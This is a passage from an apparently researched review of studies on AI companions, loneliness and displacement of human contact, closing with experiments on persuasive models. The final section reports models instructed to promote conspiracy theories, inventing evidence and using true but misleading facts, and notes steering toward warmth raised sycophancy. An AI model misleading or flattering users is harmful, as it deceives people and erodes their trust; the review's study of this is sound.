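Under the sample-size rule from the first section, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect with 183 people split evenly was 2.8 × √(2/91.5), or about 0.41 SD. Only 155 people finished and entered the analysis, which raises the figure to about 0.45 SD. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial would probably have missed an effect the size of the 0.20 SD fall in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found with an approving AI.

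The groups did differ significantly in their desire for company. Participants rated statements such as "I want or need company right now" from 1 to 5. Replika users averaged 1.95 after a week and 1.94 after two, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 among the word-game players, though the groups were similar on the first and last days. If chatting with Replika had satisfied people's need for company, their scores should have been lower. However, a higher score may mean that someone lacks company, and the researchers did not record whether participants went on to see anyone. They also tested five outcomes at several points in time, so this result needs replication.

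A five-week study of 149 people by Chandra and colleagues, described by Guingrich and Graziano, had broadly similar results. Participants asked to use a chatbot every day for social and emotional conversations became more attached to it but not dependent on it. They also came to like spending time with other people more, although Guingrich and Graziano do not say whether this increase was larger than in the comparison group.

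Participants did not find Replika hard to give up. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 of those in the Replika group had kept using the app, while 40 of those in the word-game group had kept playing. The participants were paid to try a companion app, though, and people who download one because they are lonely may find it harder to stop.

### Seeing a mind in the chatbot

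Guingrich and Graziano argue that the overall result hides differences between participants. People who wanted company more at the start attributed more human qualities to Replika, such as feelings and consciousness. Those who did so reported that it had a bigger impact on their dealings with family and friends.

The researchers combined these two links in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the connection between two things runs through a third. Multiplying the strengths of the two links, 0.54 and 0.30, gives about 0.16 for the path through human qualities. That is more than half of the total connection between wanting company and reporting an impact, which was 0.29.

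This is much weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups. The trial randomly assigned who used Replika, but not who wanted company or who saw a mind in the app. Someone enthusiastic about AI might give high ratings on both questions without either causing the other. Causation could also run the other way, since a user who believes that Replika has improved her marriage may therefore start to see it as more human.

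The word-game group gives another reason for doubt. Players who attributed human qualities to the games also reported a bigger impact on their relationships, and the strength of that link (0.31) was almost the same as for Replika. A word game seems unlikely to affect someone's relationships by seeming human, so at least part of the link probably reflects how people fill in questionnaires. However, the link between wanting company and seeing human qualities appeared only among Replika users.

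The outcome was also people's own opinion of Replika's impact. The researchers measured the size of the impact by how far each answer was from neutral, so "very harmful" and "very helpful" scored the same. People who saw Replika as more human mostly thought it had helped, and their scores on the separate scale of social health were not detectably different. The paper's suggestion that the finding may be "cause for concern" therefore goes further than the data.

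More vulnerable participants, such as those with low self-esteem or mental health conditions, did not report a greater impact than the rest. This is only slightly reassuring, because with 31 vulnerable people and 47 others, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 SD or larger.

### Assigned conditions and heavy use

A larger trial avoided the problem of small groups, but every group used a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the rest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

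The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine combinations. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use.

A revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on these outcomes, even though the conditions changed how people and the AI talked to each other. Each of the three modes had about 327 people, enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.22 SD. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that switching from text to voice, or from impersonal to personal topics, does not have even a moderate effect over a month.

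The finding that attracted the most attention was that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less with other people and depended more on the AI. But they chose how long to spend beyond the five minutes, so their loneliness could have come first, as in surveys of heavy users. The associations were also small, as Guingrich and Graziano point out.

Across all groups, participants on average became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. To find out whether heavy use itself does harm, researchers would have to assign how long people use the chatbot, for example five minutes a day for some and an hour for others.

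### Turning warmth up and down inside a model

Kirk and colleagues controlled the AI's behaviour more precisely than any of the other trials did. They varied its relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a bond, such as claiming to have feelings, disclosing things about itself and showing signs of personal investment. They did this by altering numbers inside the model while it was writing, rather than by the usual method of giving each version of the chatbot different instructions.

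A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers before it chooses the next word. The researchers collected thousands of examples in which a warm, friendly reply and a formal, distant one answered the same message. They used these to train a further list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer makes the warm reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the formal reply more likely:

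new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The trial set the multiplier λ to one of five values, from −1 (the coolest) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (the warmest). If a user mentions a tiring day, the model might offer a brief tip about sleep at −1, while at +1 it might claim to know the feeling and ask to hear everything. Steering requires access to a model's internal workings, so the trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta has made available to download.

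Steering is also harder for users to undo than written instructions. In simulated conversations, a user asked the AI partway through to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. Chatbots that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Turning up the dial made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. On a standard test, its sycophancy rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. Some of the apparent effect of warmth could therefore be an effect of flattery.

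In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss emotional and personal matters and half to debate government policy. They also gave half the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations, which made little difference to most outcomes. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the AI once and answered more questions roughly a month later.

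### Liking it less and wanting it more

Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can persist after liking fades, as when someone keeps opening a phone game that has begun to bore them.

The table compares people who had either warm version with people who had either cool version. Differences are in points on a 100-point scale, except for the two health scores, which are in standard deviations.

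| Measure | Warm AI minus cool AI | How the difference changed over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change |
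| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) | Measured only before and after |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) | Measured only before and after |

People found the warm AI more engaging than the cool one, but the gap shrank by 62% between the first session and the twentieth. Users tired of the warm versions, though about half of the narrowing came from their growing to like the cool ones. A company that tests a warm chatbot only on users' first impressions would overestimate how much they will enjoy it a month later. In an older study of 118 people, summarised by Guingrich and Graziano, participants also became less drawn to a chatbot called Mitsuku and told it less about themselves over seven short chats in three weeks.

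Each Friday, participants also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Their ratings rose by about two points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions of the AI. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to it. They may have grown steadily more attached, or they may have been reacting that week to a permanent goodbye instead of a weekend's pause. The difference between warm and cool versions is more reliable, because everyone's access ended at the same time.

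Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting more AI companionship all peaked at the moderately warm setting of +0.5. At +1, the warmest setting, the AI's displays of emotion and claims to have had life experiences seem to have put people off. The researchers also tested 100 models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 would score about +0.28 on the same scale, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the peak.

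The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. For 23%, wanting had risen while liking had fallen, which they treat as a signal of dependency. But about a quarter of people would have landed in that group if both ratings had drifted up or down at random.

The comparison between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence. The warm AI put about four more people in every hundred into that group than the cool AI did. Among people who had both a warm AI and emotional conversations, the increase was about nine in a hundred. However, wanting was measured only by the question about sadness at parting, and such sadness falls short of the compulsion that the word "dependency" suggests.

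After four weeks of talking to the AI, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had talked to it once, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group did. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and those willing to sign up for a month of daily conversations may be more inclined to say goodbye anyway.

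### What happened to people's health and relationships

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the month. They combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score, the latter covering mainly loneliness and connectedness.

The estimated effect of a warm AI rather than a cool one was 0.04 SD on social health (plausible range −0.02 to 0.10) and zero on emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05). These estimates are far more precise than those from the Replika trial, and they make even a small benefit or harm from the AI's warmth unlikely. They don't show what would have happened to people without an AI.

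They also bear on the idea that a chatbot affects people's relationships when it seems to have a mind. Users were randomly assigned AIs that differed in warmth, and the warm versions seemed more conscious to them, by 11 points out of 100. If seeing a mind in a chatbot changed how people got on with others, some difference in social health might have appeared. Opposite effects could still have cancelled out in the scores, with some users drawing closer to their friends and others drifting away.

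The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the AI's warmth. After a month, people who had discussed their feelings and personal problems had slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy (0.06 SD). Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the policy group was slightly better off (0.09 SD) and the emotional group was no worse off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something better. This is plausible, but it depends on comparing two studies, and people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

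Warm AI did improve people's mood during a session, by 2.5 points more than cool AI, and that advantage shrank over the month too.

### A fellow student or a chatbot

None of the trials described so far included human company. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and her colleagues included it in a trial of 296 students in their first term at university, when many people are short of friends. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned each student to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student chosen at random, some chatted with an AI "friend" called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

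The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, like an ideal supportive friend. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% in both the Sam and journal groups.

If the groups were equal, each had about 99 people, so the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.40 SD or larger. A small benefit from Sam is still possible, but the falls with Sam and the journal were nearly identical, so there is no sign of one. The advantage of a human peer is better supported, but several things could explain it.

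Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the peers met briefly in person before they began texting, whereas nobody could meet Sam. A third of the students who texted a peer exchanged contact details to stay in touch. Gaining an acquaintance on campus, who could invite them to a study group or sit with them at lunch, may have helped them as much as the texting itself. De Freitas (2026) adds in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. This objection is probably the least important, because memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

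Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathy was not the problem. But students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li's explanation is that a chatbot's user can receive a lot but, as she told UBC, "you never have the chance to give something back." Feeling that you matter to somebody may ease loneliness more than being comforted does.

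The researchers did not vary how much support students gave, so this explanation still needs to be tested. They could ask some pairs to take turns helping each other and, in other pairs, have one person do all the listening. Even if the pattern does not explain the loneliness result, it matters for prosocial behaviour, because students apparently get less practice in looking after another person when they spend an evening texting Sam than when they text a classmate.

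### An app that sends users to other people

Sam's conversations involved only the student, but the chatbot in the *NEJM AI* trial also encouraged students to connect with other people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave students a well-being app called Flourish. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks students how they feel, talks it over with them and then suggests an activity, such as keeping a journal, going for a walk, paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation with another person.

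The trial ran for six weeks in autumn 2024 with 486 students at three American institutions. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive the app or join a waiting list. They asked the app group to open it at least twice a week, and the group used it on about three and a half days a week.

Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, as students settled in, but it fell slightly faster among those with the app. They also reported a stronger sense of belonging, and by the sixth week their positive feelings were 0.33 SD higher than the waiting group's. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not detectably change. The paper's summary also lists closeness to the community among the gains, but that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

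The findings are encouraging but fragile. The effect on loneliness was very small, with a p-value of about 0.04. Six of about a dozen outcomes improved significantly more over time in the app group, with p-values between 0.020 and 0.047, but a strict correction for testing that many outcomes would require a p-value below about 0.004. Chance alone would rarely produce six such results if the outcomes were independent. But students who are pleased with an app may answer all the questions a little more cheerfully, which would improve several scores together.

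Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with a waiting list cannot rule this out. Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and holds shares. The three researchers who recruited the students and collected the data reported no conflicts of interest.

Flourish and Sam therefore differ in too many ways to tell why one appeared to reduce loneliness and the other did not. Cachia and colleagues suspect that Sunnie's suggestions to do something with other people helped. The most direct test would be to give everyone the same chatbot but have it make those suggestions to only half of them. Researchers could then count the compliments and conversations that followed, which would provide the record of behaviour that these trials lack.

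### Why relief may not add up

Other experiments have found that talking to an AI companion does make people feel less lonely. De Freitas, who has run several of them, summarises the results in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. A conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an AI built for practical tasks. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

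These results can be true even if the chatbot leaves a student no less lonely after two weeks. Suppose a student's loneliness is 50 out of 100 every evening, drops to 42 after a chat, and returns to 50 by the next evening. A researcher who measures it just before and just after each daily chat will record an 8-point drop each time, but one who measures it only on the first and fifteenth days, before that day's chat, will record no change.

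De Freitas's own data are consistent with this. In a week-long study, people felt relief each day, but it did not build up from one session to the next. Li told 404 Media that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard." The students who talked to Sam did feel less negative afterwards, but they did not become less lonely over the two weeks.

The same reasoning may explain why a stranger did no better than an AI in a single conversation but did better over two weeks. Both offer little more than a sympathetic reply on the first day, but by the fourteenth the student has come to know the stranger. The next section covers year-long surveys, which can track such differences for longer but lack random assignment.

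Temporary relief still has some value, particularly when nobody else is awake, and a person who feels calmer may be easier to live with that evening. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the UBC trial, notes that students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions might do more for isolated older adults. None of the five trials set out to recruit people who were already isolated, for whom the alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation at all.

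## Finding out whether AI company replaces human company

The randomised trials lasted six weeks at most, and most of their participants used a chatbot because researchers had asked them to. The worry about displacement mainly concerns people who choose an AI companion themselves and use it for years. Researchers have followed such users for about a year through repeated surveys and their online posts, but without random assignment.

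### Three explanations for the same pattern

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening and hardly sees his friends. The chatbot may have taken the time he used to spend with them. Or his friends may have drifted away first, leaving him with evenings to fill (reverse causation). Or he may have lost his job, which left him without the company of his colleagues and with more time to chat. His answers to a questionnaire would look the same in all three cases. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) raises both reverse causation and an unknown third factor as possible explanations for the findings of earlier research on companion apps and mental health.

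If companion users talk to other people less this year than last, AI is not necessarily the reason, because people were already talking less before ChatGPT existed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, in which the number of words spoken per day fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, a total decline of 28%.

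### What repeated surveys add

By questioning the same people several times, researchers can examine which change came first. A simple version of the analysis uses two equations:

later AI use = a × earlier AI use + b × earlier loneliness

later loneliness = c × earlier loneliness + d × earlier AI use

A positive b means that lonely people tend to turn to AI, and a positive d means that people who use AI more tend to become lonelier afterwards. If both are positive, loneliness and AI use may each increase the other. This is better evidence than a single survey because each equation accounts for people's starting levels.

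But chatbot use can come before an increase in loneliness without causing it. A woman might hear in March that her closest friend is moving abroad, start talking to a companion chatbot in April, and feel much lonelier by August, after the friend has left. The move caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness. Researchers can adjust for events like this only if they ask about them.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

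Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested over a year whether social chatbot use predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later use. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot socially in the past four months, which could mean asking for advice on a life decision as well as seeking company.

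The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. With a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, isolation predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted greater isolation after that. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

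The evidence that loneliness leads people to AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI makes them lonelier. Dunn attributes the difference to isolation being a changeable feeling, while social connection is closer to a stable view of oneself. That is plausible, but the analyses were exploratory, and one question is less reliable than a longer questionnaire.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, including breakups and moves. Breakups tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the link between the two, though something the study didn't measure might. Both measures concern how people feel, and someone can feel more isolated while seeing friends as often as ever.

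### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, directly asked 1,182 American adults about their time with other people. All had used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented personas, for more than a month. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey. About a quarter of these (108 people) had stopped using the chatbots, and the researchers counted their later use as zero.

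The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how freely they confided in them. The intensity score combined time spent using the chatbots with answers to questions such as whether people would be sorry to lose them. Participants also gave six ratings of their well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and support. In the second survey only, they estimated how long they had spent with other people in person each day over the past week, on a six-step scale from under 10 minutes to over three hours.

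People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still use them intensively a year later, and to use them more for company. But their early use did not directly predict their later well-being once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use (−0.03, p = 0.51). The links were clearer within the second survey, where more intensive users had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with people.

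### How small the indirect effect is

Zhang and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between AI use and well-being ran through time with people. With every measure in standard deviations, the calculation for intensity of use is:

link from AI use to time with people = −0.17

link from time with people to well-being = 0.14

indirect effect = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose chatbot use is one standard deviation above average would therefore have well-being about 0.02 SD lower by this route. Judging from the spread of the six ratings, that is roughly 0.03 points on their seven-point scale. The result is statistically significant, but no individual would notice so small a difference.

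The paper's abstract overstates the finding when it says that reduced contact "mainly explained" the links between AI use and lower well-being. The link between current intensity of AI use and well-being was −0.08 before the researchers adjusted for time with people and −0.06 afterwards, so contact accounts for between a quarter and a third of it. The remaining link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it had not disappeared.

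For displacement, the −0.17 matters more than the product. The paper does not report how much people's answers about time in person varied. If they varied about as much as answers about time with chatbots, −0.17 would be a quarter of a step on the scale, or about 15 minutes a day for someone in the middle. Such a loss would matter if the chatbot had caused it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that friends and relatives would lose that company too.

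The survey cannot show that AI company replaced human company. AI use, time with people and well-being were all measured in the same survey, and the multiplication would also give −0.02 if low spirits had kept people at home and they had then turned to the chatbot out of boredom. Nobody asked about time with people at the start, so it is also unknown whether heavy users saw people less than they had a year earlier.

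Work could be a hidden cause, because the researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots, but not for employment. The question about time spent with people in person included colleagues and classmates. People who had lost a job or begun working from home would have seen fewer people and perhaps had more time for Character.AI.

The researchers also replaced people's current use with a measure that combined their earlier and current use. The more weight they gave to earlier use, the weaker the link between this combined measure and later well-being. This could be because the link mostly reflected people's circumstances at the time of the second survey, or because year-old answers are a poorer guide to recent use.

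Finally, 63% of the original sample did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Intensive users were less likely to return, as were people with high well-being, so the second survey may have had too few contented heavy users. That could exaggerate the link between heavy use and unhappiness. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for dropout, but this can't remove bias from characteristics they did not measure. The fall in average life satisfaction between the surveys, from 4.99 to 4.41 out of 7, is not evidence of harm, because the second average covers only those who returned, who had been less happy to begin with.

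### Replika users before and after they posted about it

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts instead of asking people to remember how they had felt. The researchers identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected all their Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who posted in forums about general chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who did not post about AI.

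The researchers matched Replika users with people whose earlier posts were similar in frequency, wording and signs of depression or loneliness. They then compared how much the groups changed.

Replika users came to write more about relationships and grief. Their posts also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the analysis covered nearly 2,000 users and is one of the first long-term causal studies of its kind.

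"Causal" is too strong, because matching on the previous year cannot account for a crisis that begins just before someone downloads the app. In the study's 18 interviews, users often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. A breakup could have led someone both to join a Replika forum and to write more unhappy posts in the following months. Some of the grief may have been for the chatbot, since *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality.

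Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says that a companion's constant support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", and that users eventually stop reaching out. The first claim fits the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which one talk with an approving AI made people expect a friend to need slightly more effort to understand them. The evidence for the second comes from the interviews, since Reddit posts can't show how often anyone saw their friends. But interviewees also described practising difficult conversations with the chatbot before having them with someone such as a supervisor.

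### Imagined companions

In two experiments by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria, 167 and 350 university students imagined talking to a chatbot and then answered questions about their well-being. Those who imagined an emotionally intelligent chatbot reported better psychological well-being but worse social well-being than those who imagined a robotic one. Petrova (2026) reported the study in September under the headline *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*. That sounds like direct evidence of displacement, but the study did not follow anyone who was using a companion.

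These answers are better evidence of how students expect such a chatbot to affect them than of how it affects its users. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, where people talked to real chatbots, a warmer AI made no clear difference to social health. Gupta and colleagues also collected online comments about Replika, including one from a user who had hardly any time left to meet friends. By their own account, some people evidently do replace human company with AI, but we can't tell from comments like these how common this is.

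### Teenagers

Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey from 2025 in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Much less is known about how this affects their friendships, and both year-long surveys included only adults.

*Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* describes the best available evidence about friendships, a study of Danish high-school students by Herbener and Damholdt. Students who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported than students who did not use chatbots. This could be because chatbots displace friends, but the results fit just as well with lonely young people turning to chatbots, a possibility raised in the study's own title.

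The psychologist Mitch Prinstein has surveyed more than 2,000 American middle-school pupils, most aged about 11 to 14. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), citing his interview with the broadcaster NPR, reports that two to four children in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child, which would be 8% to 16% of a class of 25. This preference is worrying in children who are still learning how to be friends, but some of them may have had few friends before they tried a chatbot.

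### Users who see more of other people

AI company can also lead to human contact. In an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Few of the experiments on coaching or advice have measured whether the effects carry over to behaviour in people's own relationships, as this one did. But this result doesn't show that using a chatbot for company every evening would have the same effect.

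Users also differ so much that an average may describe few of them. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five types, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected through the AI. The five types differed only slightly in loneliness, so people with the closest bonds were not much lonelier than the rest, but a single survey can't rule out that AI company had replaced human company.

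The amount of use is also a poor guide. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues, which Sahandi and Banks summarise, found seven types of user, including lonely people who used companions lightly and well-adjusted people who used them moderately. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes a similar point, that the same amount of use can be casual fun for one person and the main way of coping for another. In a survey of 277 companion users, *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) found that intimacy with AI also depends on age and on how people generally form attachments.

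People with few human ties may be most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. The study, by some of the same researchers as the Character.AI follow-up, surveyed people only once, so these users may have sought support because they were already unhappy.

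### Attachment and addiction

Public debate often treats displacement as part of a larger problem of attachment or addiction to AI. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies and found no proof of either. In attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it when distressed, rely on it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated from it. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Liking a chatbot, or using it every day for reassurance, meets neither definition.

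The review is a reason to use the words "attachment" and "addiction" carefully, but it does not show that attachment and addiction never occur. Its set of studies had to be reconstructed after the original search records were lost, and is not presented as complete. Julian De Freitas argues that attachment theory does fit people's bonds with AI companions, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. The grief that some users feel after an update does resemble distress at separation.

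Neuroscience News describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared that they were. Some reported harm to their relationships. Researchers chose the posts because they mentioned addiction, so the sample can't show how common the problem is. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists.

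Displacement does not depend on either label, because someone who feels no bond with a chatbot can still spend an evening on it that they would otherwise have spent with a friend.

### A trial that could detect displacement

The trials in the previous section show that randomly assigning people to use companions is practical with willing newcomers, although Yuan and colleagues argue that it would be neither practical nor ethical. Researchers could also ask a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users to cut down for a few months, with support for anyone who found this distressing. If AI had been replacing human company, those who cut down should start to see other people more.

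A trial with newcomers would need at least three groups: one using a companion chatbot, one spending as much time on a solitary pastime such as word games, and one with no assigned task. Suppose people with no task spend two hours a day with others. If the chatbot group falls to 100 minutes while the word-game group stays at two hours, AI company is displacing human company. If both fall to 100 minutes, any solitary hobby would have had the same effect. If neither falls, the chatbot has probably replaced something else, such as television. The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues measured how much people socialised but had only chatbot groups.

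Researchers would have to record participants' contact with other people before, during and after the period of AI use, preferably with short daily diaries, since people remember a whole week poorly. They should count time with friends and family separately from time with colleagues. They could also ask a friend or relative how often the participant had called or visited, without saying whether the participant had been given an AI companion.

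The trial would have to be large. If the whole link of −0.17 SD in the Character.AI study were causal, a trial that raised chatbot use by one standard deviation would need about 540 people per group to detect it, by the formula given earlier. If the trial raised use by only half as much, the expected effect would be 0.085 SD, and it would need about 2,170 per group. Researchers could reduce that number by measuring contact at the start and adjusting for how sociable each person already was. If early and later contact had a correlation of 0.7, they would need about 1,110 per group. But if only 37% of people answered the final survey, as in the Character.AI study, they would have to recruit about 3,000 per group to end up with that many.

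Researchers should also decide in advance to compare people who start with many friends and people who start with few, because opposite effects in the two groups could cancel out in the average. That comparison would require even more participants.

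## Designing and testing a model that persuades

Several of the experiments deliberately used AI to change people's minds, by correcting a false belief or making an opponent's case. A developer who wants chatbots to improve how people treat each other might build this kind of persuasion into a product, but the methods that make a model good at correcting false beliefs can also make it good at spreading them.

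### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues compared the two uses in four experiments, the last of which included the mock social media posts described earlier. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against a theory the participant had named. They allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. They released the work in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* and later retitled it *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

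The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o spread conspiracy beliefs about as well as it corrected them. Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

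Participants showed little sign of noticing that the AI was misleading them. They rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against it, and in the first experiment their trust in AI rose more after the AI had misled them.

The researchers then told the misled participants that the AI might have lied, and had a second AI rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the AI misled them. This suggests such beliefs can be corrected, but the correction came minutes after the lie, and outside an experiment someone might not hear one for months.

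Requiring accuracy reduced the AI's ability to mislead by roughly two-thirds and did not detectably weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories. The share of its supporting claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%. In 15% of conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it still raised belief by selecting true facts that gave a false impression, which checking each claim separately would not catch. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment separately and treat its results as exploratory.

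GPT-5.2, also tested in the fourth experiment, mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So a capable model can resist being used to mislead people, but the other three companies' models did not.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Studies of political persuasion show which features a developer would have to adjust to make a model persuasive, and how much each adjustment reduces its accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They then used AI, checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

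| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power, with later training held constant | 1.8 | More claims accurate |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 | For a newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims accurate instead of 78% |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect on the user's belief | 2.3 | 2.2 percentage points fewer claims accurate |
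| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 | 12.5 percentage points fewer claims accurate |

The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's opinion, then used those predictions to choose replies. This method made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

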